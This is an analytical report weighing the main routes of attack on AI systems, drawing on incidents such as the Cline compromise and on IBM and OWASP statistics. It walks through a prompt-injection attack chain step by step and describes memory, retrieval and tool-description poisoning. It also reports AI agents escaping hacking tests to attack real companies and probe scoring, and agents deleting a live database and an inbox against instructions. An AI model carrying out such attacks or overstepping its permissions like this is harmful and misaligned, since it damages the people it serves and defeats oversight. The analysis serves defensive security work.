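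Unit 42 describes cases in which thieves found an accidentally exposed key and connected it to a transfer station within minutes. The charges came to nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped them. Business Standard reports this as "millions of dollars", which is more than Unit 42's report supports. Unit 42 says it is seeing more such cases but doesn't say how many, so the typical loss could be far smaller.

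Thieves find keys in badly protected code repositories and file shares, or take them from infected computers. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analysed data stolen from 5,871 infected machines and posted on Telegram in August 2026, and found thousands of session tokens that still worked. A session token proves that a user has already logged in, so the thief doesn't need the password. An attacker may not have to steal anything if the owner has left an AI service open. Sysdig reports that criminals scan the internet for such services, check what access they provide and sell that access.

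Worms like Shai-Hulud also collect AI keys, and Unit 42 thinks the stolen keys could supply transfer stations for years. An investigator who looks into an unexpected bill might record a stolen credential as the cause, even if the theft began with a corrupted package. CloudSEK, a security company quoted by Business Standard, says stolen credentials can work for weeks or months, though the corrupted package that copied them may disappear within minutes.

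Token jacking may not be an attack on an AI system. A thief who runs up a bill on the company's key gains no influence over its coding agent, and neither does someone who copies a model's weights. The company loses money, as it would if a stranger used its phone account. Losing a developer's account is more dangerous than losing a key, because the thief may be able to create new keys, remove spending limits and switch off the logs that would reveal the theft. Raj Shastrakar, who heads Unit 42 in India, told Business Standard that the damage depends on the permissions attached to the account.

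### Two tests that reached real companies

AI companies test how well their models can hack, and in 2026 they lost control of some of these tests. In July, OpenAI agents in one test broke into Hugging Face, the model repository. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

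At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. One model, Mythos 5, had put a malicious package on PyPI that ran on 15 outside systems, according to the news agency Anadolu.

Advocates of the runtime view can fairly count both incidents as failures of ordinary containment. A test environment for hacking should have no way to reach other people's computers, whatever the model inside it tries to do. But nobody broke into OpenAI's or Anthropic's agents, so the incidents are weak evidence about how attackers get into AI systems. The owners of the 15 systems suffered a supply chain compromise and had no control over the settings of Anthropic's tests.

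### Damage without an attacker

The second half of the argument, about permissions, applies even without an attacker. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, an online programming tools company, when the agent deleted his live database. Lemkin said he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating the databases its agent works on from the ones customers rely on.

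The agent had permission to delete the database and did so when it shouldn't have. No one had sent it a hostile message or corrupted its software. Similarly, an OpenClaw user's agent deleted the contents of an inbox, according to Claw Times, a minor news site citing an OWASP summary.

These cases show why excessive agency is a weakness rather than a route into the system. An attacker who got in through a hostile message, a corrupted package or a backdoor could have used the same permission to delete Lemkin's database, so removing that permission would have limited the damage from every route.

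This can make restricting permissions a very good use of money. The imaginary company in the first section loses $1.55 million a year across all four routes. If removing permissions its agents don't need reduced the average loss per attack by a fifth on every route, it would save $310,000 a year. Closing its open services would save $180,000. The one-fifth reduction is invented, like the other figures, and the saving would be much smaller if the agents needed most of their permissions for their work. Lemkin's agent presumably needed to change some database, but it didn't need to change the live one.

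### Whether "runtime" wins by definition

An advocate could describe almost any attack on an AI system as a runtime attack. A model reads hostile emails while it is running. A corrupted package steals credentials because someone left them within its reach. Even Haryati and Zychlinski's backdoored model could leak its secret only when the sandbox left a network service open. If "runtime" covers every case in which better settings would have reduced the harm, it covers nearly all attacks, so a defender learns nothing useful from hearing that it is the main route.

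The first section defines runtime exploitation more narrowly, by how the attacker first got in. The attacks on Flowise and Langflow fit that definition. The Codex and Cursor flaws don't, because an attacker needs prompt injection to exploit them, and neither does the Replit case, which had no attacker. Token jacking fits only when the thief gains some control over the victim's system and didn't get the key from a corrupted package. That leaves a much less impressive list, with many attempts but few publicly documented cases of serious harm to someone's AI system, so the claim that such cases are common has to rest on surveys like IBM's.

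The best reply is that runtime weaknesses belong together because the same people fix them in the same ways. An engineer who closes open services, installs patches and removes unneeded permissions doesn't need to know which kind of attack is coming. Someone deciding what to do next may reasonably care more about these shared fixes than about where the attacker started.

Advocates can add that the other routes often depend on ordinary weaknesses somewhere. Better runtime security at Trivy and TanStack would probably have prevented both supply chain attacks, since each began with an unsafe setting in the project's automation. This argument is strong for people who run such projects but less useful to their customers. A company that installed LiteLLM could not have corrected Trivy's settings, however well it ran its own servers.

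Clark also expects AI to make neglected servers more dangerous. Trying every old flaw against every exposed machine used to take time and some skill, but an agent can now do it for very little money. His evidence is one attacker, and he told CyberScoop that Sysdig had not yet seen it strike other victims. The forecast is still plausible because the work is repetitive and an agent loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. It also helps defenders set priorities, since most of the flaws an agent would try already have patches.

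## Why the same attack can be counted under different routes

In February 2026, a corrupted release of Cline, a free coding agent, installed a second AI agent on the computers of people who downloaded it. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) classes this as a supply chain attack. Willison (2026) describes it as a chain that started with prompt injection. Gooding, in *Cline CLI npm Package Compromised via Suspected Cache Poisoning Attack*, names a weakness in the project's build pipeline. All three descriptions are fair, but someone counting attacks from headlines would record three different causes for one event.

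### From a bug report to a corrupted package

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers gave an AI agent the job of sorting new bug reports on the project's GitHub page. The agent could run commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could set it to work by filing a report. The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, describes how an outsider could have used it to take over Cline's releases:

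1. The attacker files a report with an instruction in its title, which the control program copies straight into the model's input.
2. The agent obeys and installs a package that the attacker controls. The attacker's code runs during installation, so the model has no chance to inspect it.
3. The code replaces files in a cache that all the project's automated jobs share.
4. The job that builds Cline's nightly test release picks up the altered files. The attacker's code now runs where the publishing credentials are.
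5. The attacker uses those credentials to publish a corrupted version of Cline.

The agent could read the project's code but not change it, and the only secret it could reach directly was a key for Anthropic's models. It was dangerous because of the shared cache and because the credentials for test releases could also publish the versions that ordinary users install. When Khan tried the first two steps on his own copy of the project, the model followed the instructions every time.

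Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, tried several more times to reach the company, and went public on 9 February. According to Cline's account in *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the maintainers removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing their credentials, but they deleted the wrong npm token. The page they used to check their work showed no active tokens, so they thought they had finished. On 17 February someone used the token that was still active to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed up for about eight hours.

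Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites roughly 4,000 downloads. GitLab's advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) lists a single change, an added command that installed the open-source agent OpenClaw. OpenClaw isn't malware, and the command didn't start its background service. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs therefore considered the impact low, according to The Hacker News (2026).

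The release was certainly corrupted, but it is unclear how the attack began. Rizwan explains the flaw and says that a third party used the token, but not how they got it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method. Khan found signs of tampering in release jobs that failed between 31 January and 3 February, possibly from a cache-poisoning tool he had published. He calls the bug-report agent the most obvious way in but doesn't claim to know.

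Other accounts go further than this evidence supports. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* and grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* both state as fact that the attacker stole the secrets through the agent. grith's account also says that Cline noticed its mistake with the token on 11 February and corrected it. But according to Cline's own correction to Khan, the company revoked the right token only after the release on 17 February.

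Prompt injection is still the most likely way the attack began. Anyone with a GitHub account could exploit the flaw for seven weeks, and the signs of tampering are in the part of the pipeline that the flaw leads to. But the only direct evidence of the model following instructions in a hostile bug report comes from Khan's tests.

### Three rules for counting

A count by first entry records the route by which the attacker first gained influence over the victim's system. That route was probably prompt injection for Cline's maintainers, but it was supply chain compromise for a programmer who installed version 2.3.0, because the attacker reached the programmer's computer through a package the programmer trusted. So anyone counting by first entry has to specify whose system they mean.

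Another rule is to classify an attack by the weakness it needed to succeed, but the Cline attack needed several. The model followed instructions in a stranger's text, the agent could run commands, the release job used a cache that other jobs could change, and the test credentials worked for real releases. If the maintainers had removed any one of these weaknesses, the attack as Khan describes it would have failed.

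The rule therefore needs a tie-break, and a reasonable one is to choose the weakness that the victim could most easily have removed. In Cline's case, this was the agent's ability to run commands, which it didn't need for sorting bug reports. Rizwan writes that giving a model this ability while it reads untrusted input amounts to giving every GitHub user the same ability. Under this tie-break, the attack counts as runtime exploitation.

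However, a tie-break based on ease of repair will almost never select prompt injection, because prompt injection has no dependable repair. Someone who worries most about weaknesses that have no repair could reasonably choose the opposite tie-break and count Cline under prompt injection again.

The third rule is to count an attack by its final effect. The Cline attack ended with a corrupted package, which is why so many headlines call it a supply chain attack. Most attacks end with stolen or deleted data, which could result from any of the four routes.

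### Recounting OWASP's eight incidents

OWASP (2026) published a round-up of AI security incidents from 1 January to 11 April 2026, and Claw Times lists the eight incidents in it. OWASP labels each incident with risks from two of its lists, so simply adding up the labels doesn't give a total for each route.

In one of the eight, attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to scout Mexican government agencies and develop ways of breaking into them, and they exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data, according to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*. OWASP labels this excessive agency, among other things. The table classifies only the other seven because this attack used AI as a tool and did not target an AI system.

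| Incident | Kind of event | First entry | Weakness it needed | Final effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw inbox deletion | Accident | None | Runtime | Data deleted |
| Meta internal agent leak | Accident | None | Runtime | Data exposed |
| Vertex AI "Double Agent" | Researchers' finding | Not specified | Runtime | Data exposed |
| Claude Code source leak and malware lure | Attack | Supply chain | Supply chain | Malicious code run |
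| Mercor and LiteLLM | Attack | Supply chain | Supply chain | Data exposed |
| Flowise | Attack | Runtime | Runtime | Malicious code run |
| GrafanaGhost | Reported flaw | Prompt injection | Runtime | Data exposed |
| **Total** | | Supply chain 2, prompt injection 1, runtime 1, none or not specified 3 | Runtime 5, supply chain 2 | Data exposed 4, malicious code run 2, data deleted 1 |

Supply chain compromise narrowly leads when incidents are counted by how the attacker first got in, but runtime weaknesses lead easily when incidents are counted by the weakness exploited. Prompt injection accounts for at most one incident, although it ranks first in OWASP's August list, and weight tampering accounts for none.

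Several of these judgements were close. The inbox belonged to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. According to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026), she had told the agent to check with her before acting and had to run to her computer to stop it. The summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) calls this a malfunction. It counts as a runtime weakness here because the agent had permission to delete emails without approval, but someone else could attribute it to the model's failure to follow her instruction. Meta gave its own leak the second-highest severity rating, although Privacy Guides reports no evidence that anyone exploited it. Without these two accidents, the runtime total by weakness falls from five to three.

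Claw Times says that someone "exploited" Google's Vertex AI, a service for building and running AI applications. SC Media instead reports that researchers found an agent with too many default permissions could extract credentials and reach other cloud resources. That scenario starts with an agent that is already misbehaving, so there is no initial point of entry to record.

The Claude Code case was the hardest to classify. Claw Times calls it a supply chain attack, and OWASP's name for it suggests that criminals used leaked source code as bait for malware. The victims trusted a download from somebody else, which resembles supply chain compromise. But a fake copy is different from a corrupted original, and the victims' computers may not have been running AI systems. A stricter count would drop the case, leaving the three routes tied at one case each when classified by first entry.

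The Mercor entry covers two victims, Mercor and LiteLLM's maintainers. The table classifies the attack by its effect on Mercor. For the maintainers, the final effect was a corrupted package, and the weakness was arguably the publishing credentials they had left accessible to a scanner. GrafanaGhost, a flaw in the AI features of Grafana's monitoring software, needed both a prompt injection and a way to send data out. The tie-break rule puts it under runtime exploitation because blocking the way out is easier than fixing the model.

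The Cline attack happened during the same period but isn't among the eight. Adding it would tie prompt injection with supply chain compromise at two each, counting by first entry. OWASP says the round-up is not exhaustive, and the next one, described by OWASP as six selected cases, mixes incidents with technical disclosures. Since one omitted case would erase supply chain compromise's lead over prompt injection, that lead isn't evidence about which route is most common.

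### Text and tools as dependencies

Another way to deal with mixed cases like Cline is to widen the meaning of "supply chain". *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on attacks against agents, argues that whatever an agent picks up while working is a dependency. Developers can list an ordinary program's dependencies and check them before release, but an agent finds some of its dependencies during the job, so nobody can list those beforehand.

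In an example from Yang and colleagues, a company's agent is booking a trip to a conference in Berlin. It searches the web for hotels and reads a blog claiming that one of them offers a corporate discount through an outside service. It then downloads and runs a library that the blog suggests. Nobody at the company had checked the blog or the library when they set up the agent. Yang and colleagues call an attacker who plants a blog or library like this a "runtime supplier". They divide the supplies into data (such as web pages, documents and the agent's saved memories) and tools.

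In this way, an attack through text can become an attack through code. The blog determines which library is used, just as the bug report in Khan's tests determined which package was used. A security team that handles hostile text and corrupted packages separately could miss the connection.

Some attacks fit the usual categories badly. Coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and the same made-up names tend to recur. An attacker can register a package under one of these names and wait for an agent to install it. The agent then depends on the attacker's package, even though no developer chose it and nobody corrupted an existing one.

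An attack can circulate among AI agents. A traditional supply chain runs from supplier to customer, but an agent that reads and writes a shared wiki acts as both supplier and customer. Yang and colleagues cite Morris II, an experimental worm made of text that gets an email assistant to leak information and forward the worm to other assistants.

The objection to this definition is that it makes supply chain compromise the main route whatever attackers do. If every email is a component and every sender a supplier, EchoLeak was a supply chain attack. GrafanaGhost would also be reclassified, so supply chain compromise would account for three of the four incidents in the table with a known first entry, although neither the attacks nor the defences against them would have changed. An advocate of the runtime view could just as easily count the same cases as runtime attacks, since Yang and colleagues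 describe their scheme as a runtime framework.

The paper's scheme assumes an attacker who hasn't compromised the model's weights, its system prompt or the computers it runs on. This leaves out weight tampering and much of runtime exploitation, so the scheme can't be used to rank the four routes. It wasn't designed for that, and the paper doesn't claim that supply chain attacks are the most common.

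The wider definition also hides differences in how much control defenders have. A company can choose which packages to install, but a public project can't choose who files bug reports. Relatedly, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that checking a tool's origin doesn't stop a manipulated agent from misusing a genuine tool.

### Adopted as trusted or received as material

This difference suggests classifying unclear cases by whether the victim adopted the component as trusted or received it as material to process. A component is adopted when somebody with authority over the system chooses to install it, connect it or rely on it. A malicious skill then counts as supply chain compromise even if it consists entirely of text, because the user installed it to guide the agent. Cline's bug reports count as material to process, because the maintainers wanted the agent to read them and had no reason to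 trust their authors.

Tool descriptions are harder to classify. An MCP server gives the model a short description of each tool, and an attacker can add instructions to that description, such as to send a copy of every file somewhere else. If the company connected the server, it adopted the description along with the tool, so the attack is supply chain compromise, even if the publisher adds the instructions months later. But some agents search for tools themselves and choose by how well the descriptions match the task, so an attacker can write a description that gets a tool chosen. No person has adopted the tool when the model reads the description, so an instruction hidden there is prompt injection. If the description only exaggerates what the tool does, the agent has chosen a bad supplier, and supply chain compromise is the better label.

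How to classify an attack through a configuration file in a code repository depends on why the programmer has the repository. A team that builds its product on somebody else's project has adopted the project's files, including any that tell a coding agent how to behave, so an attack through one of them is a supply chain attack. A programmer who downloads a stranger's project to check whether it is safe hasn't adopted its files, so the attack belongs under another route. If the agent reads the file and follows an instruction in it, the attack is prompt injection. If the agent's software runs a command from the file without asking, the attack doesn't depend on an error by the model and is runtime exploitation, like the Flowise flaw.

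The test also separates altered configuration files from altered models. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) left a model's weights unchanged and altered two files distributed with it, a settings file and a wrapper that prepares the model's input and formats its output. When hidden values in the two files matched, the wrapper changed what the user saw. They tried this with fifteen models.

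In one scenario, a developer downloads the whole bundle from a public repository, thinking it is an official release. This is supply chain compromise because the developer has adopted the bundle, although a user might think that somebody had tampered with the weights. The attack has a practical weakness. The change appears only if the running system has a secret key that the attacker keeps out of the published files, so the attacker would need some way to supply it.

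A document store is the collection of files that an assistant searches before answering. If a company buys a ready-made collection of legal texts in which the seller has planted instructions, the attack is a supply chain compromise, because the company adopted the collection. If customers can add files by sending in support requests, the same instructions can arrive in submitted material, and the attack is prompt injection. In either case, the planted text can stay inactive for a long time. Yang and colleagues cite an attack in which poisoned entries did nothing until a question contained a particular trigger. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on various tasks.

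An agent's own memory can make material look trusted. In another attack that Yang and colleagues describe, an outsider with no access to the agent's memory asks questions worded to make the agent save malicious notes. The agent later retrieves these notes as its own records. Anyone applying the test has to ask how the text first entered the system, because once retrieved it looks like something the owner adopted.

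The test doesn't classify every case. Suppose a stranger sends in a document containing a false bank account number for one of the company's suppliers, and the assistant repeats the number to an accountant. The document arrived as material, but it contained no instructions, so it doesn't meet the definition of prompt injection. It isn't weight tampering either, because nobody trained the model on it. The attack is closest to ordinary fraud carried out through an AI system, and a filter that searches for hidden instructions would not catch it.

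## What surveys and incident records show about frequency and cost

Eight incidents are too few to rank the routes. People who rank supply chain compromise first can cite a much larger source, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, held 3,470 interviews for the report at 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches between March 2024 and February 2025. IBM sponsored, analysed and published the research.

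Of these 600 organisations, 13% said a security incident involving one of their AI models or applications had led to a breach. All of them had already had a breach of some kind, so the share among organisations in general must be lower. IBM asked what kind of incident it was and accepted more than one answer.

| IBM's category | Share | Organisations (estimated) | Closest of the four routes |
|---|---|---|---|
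| Supply chain, including compromised apps, APIs and plug-ins | 30% | 23 | Supply chain compromise or runtime exploitation |
| Model inversion | 24% | 19 | None |
| Model evasion | 21% | 16 | Prompt injection, if the model is a language model |
| Prompt injection | 17% | 13 | Prompt injection |
| Data poisoning | 15% | 12 | Weight tampering |

The estimates come from multiplying each share by 78, which is 13% of 600.

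In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs private training data by studying a model's answers. For example, someone might question a model trained on medical records until they can piece together one patient's details. Model inversion, like weight theft, isn't one of the four routes in this comparison.

Model evasion means manipulating a model's input to make it misbehave, such as changing a few dots on a scanned cheque so that a bank's model misreads the amount. This definition also covers prompt injection, because a hostile email is a manipulated input too. IBM didn't publish how many organisations reported both, so the combined share could be anywhere from 21% to 38%. It is 21% if every organisation that reported prompt injection also reported evasion, and 38%, which is more than the supply chain figure, if none reported both.

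The answers about data poisoning are hard to believe if the respondents used the term as researchers do. Even Banerjee and Aarne named no victim, so a dozen breaches from poisoned training data would be a major finding. The victims may have kept quiet, but it seems more likely that some respondents used the term loosely, perhaps for false documents in the files an assistant searches. The respondents included chief executives and heads of finance as well as security staff. An executive might also call any chatbot leak of confidential information "inversion".

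### A gap of ten organisations

Supply chain compromise leads prompt injection by 13 percentage points, or about ten organisations. If Ponemon had picked the organisations at random, the 95% margin of error on this gap would be:

1.96 × √[(*a* + *b* − 2*c* − (*a* − *b*)²) / *n*]

Here *a* is the supply chain share (0.30), *b* is the prompt injection share (0.17), *c* is the share that gave both answers, and *n* is 78. The overlap *c* matters because an organisation that gave both answers adds nothing to the gap. The five shares add up to 107%, so if every organisation gave at least one answer, at most 7% can have given both of these. The margin of error is 14.9 points with no overlap and 12.4 points with the largest possible overlap, so it is about the same size as the 13-point gap.

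The 23 to 13 split could be due to chance. If no organisation gave both answers and the two kinds of incident were equally common, chance alone would split 36 organisations at least this unevenly about one time in eight. The lead over model inversion is about four organisations, which is even weaker evidence of a real difference.

The survey is less reliable than these figures suggest, because Ponemon's researchers chose organisations using their own judgement rather than at random. IBM thinks this favoured organisations with more mature security programmes, and warns that margins of error can't properly be applied to the data. IBM also didn't test whether organisations that refused to take part differed from those that did.

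Two other groups could change the order. The first is the 8% of the 600, or about 48 organisations, that weren't sure whether their breach had involved an AI security incident. If ten of those had suffered a prompt injection and none a supply chain compromise, the two would be tied. This is plausible because an organisation that can't tell what happened probably lacks the records needed to trace a prompt injection. The second group is the 20% that reported an incident involving "shadow AI", meaning AI that employees use without approval. That is about 120 organisations, more than the 78 in the table, and IBM doesn't break their incidents down by type of attack.

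So the survey provides weak evidence that supply chain compromise is more common than prompt injection, and almost no evidence of how much more common it is.

### The same answer under another name

In IBM's next survey, published on 29 July 2026, more than 20% of 602 organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, up from 13% (IBM, 2026). The rise is too large to be sampling error if the samples were random, but IBM recruits different organisations each year, and more of them presumably now have AI systems to attack.

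Compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins tied with cloud misconfigurations affecting AI systems as the most common cause, at 27% each. (An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another.) IBM had counted compromised apps, APIs and plug-ins as supply chain compromise in 2025, but in 2026 it described them as weaknesses in "surrounding systems". Readers of the summaries alone could easily conclude that the leading cause had changed from supply chain compromise to ordinary runtime weaknesses, although the top answer was nearly the same in both years.

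IBM's category covers both supply chain compromise, such as a malicious update to a plug-in, and runtime exploitation, such as an attack through an exposed API or an unpatched Flowise server. On these two answers alone, supply chain compromise could account for 0% to 27% of the 2026 incidents, depending on how those in IBM's category divide between the two. Runtime exploitation could account for 27% to 54%, depending also on how many organisations gave both answers.

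Advocates of the runtime view can find better support elsewhere in the survey. In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), Kessem reports that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls on their AI. Neither this figure nor the previous year's 97% proves on its own that missing controls cause breaches, because missing controls might be equally common among organisations without such a breach. People often quote both figures as though they were proof.

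According to the same article, only 40% of all the organisations surveyed used access controls on AI models and data, and 60% did not. If a fifth of the organisations had an AI-related breach and 92% of that fifth lacked controls, then about 52% of the organisations without a breach must have lacked them too. That difference is large enough to take seriously, but it may be partly misleading. An organisation that has just had a breach is more likely to decide that its controls weren't "proper", and some of the others may have had little AI to control. Still, this is better evidence for fixing permissions than anything in the survey's list of attack types.

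Kessem also reports similar incident rates for open-source models and AI from outside vendors. She infers that how a company manages its AI matters more than where the AI came from. The similar rates are weak evidence against the view that downloaded models are the main danger, though the figures would not include undiscovered backdoors.

Both surveys are also out of date. The second covers breaches up to February 2026, a few weeks before the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM, so next year's edition may well show more supply chain compromise.

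### What the breaches cost

In 2025, the average breach that involved an attack on an organisation's AI cost $4.46 million, about the same as the $4.44 million average for all breaches. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives average costs for two types of attack on AI, $6.07 million for breaches with model inversion and $5.89 million for breaches with prompt injection, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches.

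By these figures, prompt injection seems to rank first, at least in damage per attack. But the figures probably come from very few organisations. If prompt injection had the same 17% share in 2026 as in 2025, about 20 organisations reported it. In a group that small, a single breach costing an extra $3.6 million would raise the average by $180,000, which is the whole difference between prompt injection and inversion.

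The average also depends on which companies are in the group. In 2025 the average breach cost $10.22 million in the United States and $2.51 million in India. Replacing three Indian organisations with three American ones would raise the average of a group of 20 by nearly $1.2 million, which is more than the $900,000 difference between the prompt injection average and the general average. That difference may be due to prompt injection itself, or to the attacks having hit companies whose breaches are costly anyway.

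IBM describes inversion and prompt injection as the most expensive types, so breaches through compromised apps, APIs and plug-ins must have averaged less than $5.89 million. They could still have caused the larger total loss because they were more common. Assuming the 17% share again, compromised apps would have cost more in total than prompt injection if they averaged more than about $3.7 million per breach. They probably did, since $3.7 million is well below the average for all breaches, but this estimate combines shares from two different years and uses IBM's mixed category.

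Across all 600 breaches in the 2025 survey, whether or not the organisation used AI, 15% began with the compromise of a vendor or the supply chain, just behind phishing at 16%. These supply chain breaches cost an average of $4.91 million and took 267 days to find and contain, the longest of any type. Breaches that began with an unpatched or otherwise exploitable flaw averaged $4.24 million and 245 days. If AI systems follow the same pattern, a supply chain compromise is somewhat more expensive and slower to contain than an attack through a software flaw.

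None of these averages can replace the invented losses in the first section's table, where a successful prompt injection cost $5,000. That table covered every successful attack, including trivial ones, while IBM's 2025 edition covered only breaches that exposed between 2,960 and 113,620 records. IBM therefore left out the largest breaches, and also attacks that expose no records, such as someone running up a huge bill on a stolen AI key or a backdoored coding model adding flaws to a bank's software. Weight tampering might do most of its harm in ways that a survey of data breaches can't record.

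The costs are also estimates. To protect confidentiality, Ponemon asked people to mark a position on a number line for each category of cost instead of giving an exact amount. IBM acknowledges that this kind of extrapolation can introduce bias. The method is reasonable for judging whether breaches cost thousands or millions of dollars, but it is too imprecise to rank two types of attack whose costs differ by 3%.

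### Votes and incidents at OWASP

OWASP (2026) published its latest list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models on 3 August. Earlier editions relied on security practitioners' votes on which risks mattered most. For this edition, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents, which count for a quarter of the ranking, with the vote counting for the rest.

According to ReversingLabs (2026), the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. The project built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to process them. About one in seven records lacked enough detail to sort, which left 6,639. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said this was the first time the project had enough data to affect its decisions.

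Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes where the vote and the incidents agreed and where they didn't.

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | How the incidents compared with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Far lower, outside the top ten |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | The same |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Close |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | No sharp disagreement |
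| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | No sharp disagreement |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Far higher, near the top |

Supply chain risks appear to rank fairly high by both votes and incidents, and well above prompt injection by incidents alone. Invicti names only prompt injection and misinformation as risks whose two rankings differ sharply, so supply chain risks presumably ranked near fourth by incidents.

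Prompt injection's first place is odd given the stated weights, and OWASP must have combined something other than ranks. In a weighted average of ranks, even if prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh on incidents, it would get 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11, or 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, if it came second on both, would get 2 and take first place. OWASP may have combined scores instead, which could let an enormous lead in the vote outweigh a poor showing on incidents. Either way, first place on this list mostly reflects how worried practitioners are.

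Their worry is still evidence, since many of them attack and defend these systems for a living and may know about incidents that never became public. But they also read the same conference talks and earlier lists, so several hundred votes contain much less information than several hundred independent judgments would.

As with OWASP's list for agents, only some of the entries are ways into a system. Misinformation, for example, doesn't need an attacker. Two of the other entries overlap. SC Media (2026) reports that OWASP's supply chain entry covers third-party models, training data and adapters, and mentions poisoning as one way to corrupt them, so a poisoned model downloaded from a public repository could count under either the fourth or the fifth entry. IBM used "supply chain" mostly to mean apps, APIs and plug-ins, so although IBM and OWASP agree that the supply chain is important, they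 are partly referring to different things.

### Why so little prompt injection is on record

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defence effect", meaning that security teams block most attacks. Another possible explanation is that damaging attacks are rare because criminals have easier ways to make money.

IBM's 2025 survey casts doubt on the defence effect, at least as a description of what ordinary companies do. Only 23% of breached organisations tested their AI models with hostile inputs, and 16% used AI security tools. These figures cover only breached organisations, so others may do better. Providers can also protect customers who do nothing themselves, as Microsoft did when it fixed Copilot after EchoLeak. If the effect is real, it probably comes more from a few large providers than from the security teams that OWASP credits.

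Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are getting better at prompt injection faster than models are getting better at detecting it. If he is right, any benefit from defences must come from the limits companies place around the models.

Much of the gap may simply reflect how vulnerability databases work. They were designed to record faults in particular versions of particular programs, such as Flowise 3.0.5. Every language model is open to prompt injection to some degree, so there is no faulty version to list and no patch to announce. When an attacker uses prompt injection against a product, the entry often describes the fault that let the attack do damage. A classifier could reasonably file the entry for the Cursor flaw, for example, under something other than prompt injection.

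Or the attacks may go unnoticed. IBM's survey offers a little support for this idea and for the filing problem, because Ponemon's interviews were confidential and didn't depend on what reached a public database. About 13 of the survey's 78 organisations with AI incidents reported prompt injection, placing it fourth of five categories. That is low, but well above its rank in OWASP's data when only incidents are counted. The comparison is rough because the survey's categories don't match OWASP's.

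Better evidence could separate these explanations:

- AI providers could publish the number of serious injection attempts they block per million tasks. A high number would support the defence effect, and a low one would suggest that few people are trying.
- Researchers could run decoy agents with weak defences, fake secrets and ordinary-looking email accounts. If attacks are common and defences are holding them off elsewhere, the decoys should lose their secrets quickly. (Decoys would miss attackers who only go after particular companies.)
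- Investigators could examine the complete logs of a random sample of real agents. Finding successful injections that nobody had reported would show that victims are failing to notice them.
- OWASP, or anyone with the records, could have people reclassify a sample by how the attacker first got in. If prompt injection rose sharply, the filing of the records would be largely to blame.

The first would probably take the least extra work, since the large providers already run filters that screen for injection attempts. The third would be the most informative but also the most intrusive, because the logs contain customers' private documents.

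The low count of prompt injection incidents is probably due mostly to the rarity of attacks and the way incidents are filed. Google's scan of the public web found few serious attempts, and for defences to explain much of the low count, organisations would have to be more diligent than IBM found. This judgement applies only to the period up to mid-2026, when relatively few agents could both read strangers' messages and do something valuable with what they read.

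### What counts as one incident

Incident counts also depend on what each source treats as a single event. Mandiant estimates that TeamPCP's campaign affected more than 1,000 cloud environments. A survey of victims could record that as hundreds of supply chain compromises, whereas a database of flaws might have only one entry for each corrupted package. A flaw in a workflow tool also gets one entry, whether attackers used it against a thousand companies or none. OWASP's method will therefore tend to understate the effect of any attack that reaches many victims at once, which is the main worry of advocates of the supply chain view.

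Combining databases can also lead to overcounting. The Cursor flaw has entries in at least two public databases, and a widely reported attack may also appear in a database of AI harms. Anyone who combines them has to find and merge these duplicates, and a classifier can fail to match two accounts of the same event when they use different names for it.

IBM may have counted some organisations twice when it stated in its 2025 summary that AI incidents led to "broad data compromise" in 60% of cases. The detailed results list no such answer. They show that intruders reached sensitive data at 31% of the affected organisations and that 29% suffered a loss of data integrity, which add up to 60%. Organisations could give several answers, so if IBM added the two shares, it counted twice every organisation that gave both. The true figure could be as low as 31%.

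Some routes are also easier to detect. A corrupted package sits in a public registry, where anyone can download it, analyze it and publish what they find, and PyPI can count the downloads. Use of a stolen AI key eventually shows up on a bill. Prompt injections and backdoors leave far fewer traces. Supply chain and runtime attacks appear in incident records far more often than prompt injection, and weight tampering appears least. The order would be roughly the same if the records reflected only how visible each kind of attack is. Some of the difference is surely real, but the records can't show how much.

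Incident counts also lag because breaches take time to discover. In IBM's 2025 survey, organisations took an average of 181 days to discover a breach, and attackers themselves revealed 19% of breaches, for example by demanding a ransom. If an attacker steals data quietly and never asks for money, the breach may not enter the statistics for a long time.

### Who does the counting

Nearly everyone who publishes figures about AI security also sells security products or services. IBM sells data protection software and consulting, and its 2026 page recommends controls for AI agents, data and cloud systems alongside its findings. Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company. Invicti sells application testing tools. OWASP (2026) also welcomed four sponsors and printed comments from industry supporters in its September announcement of the new list.

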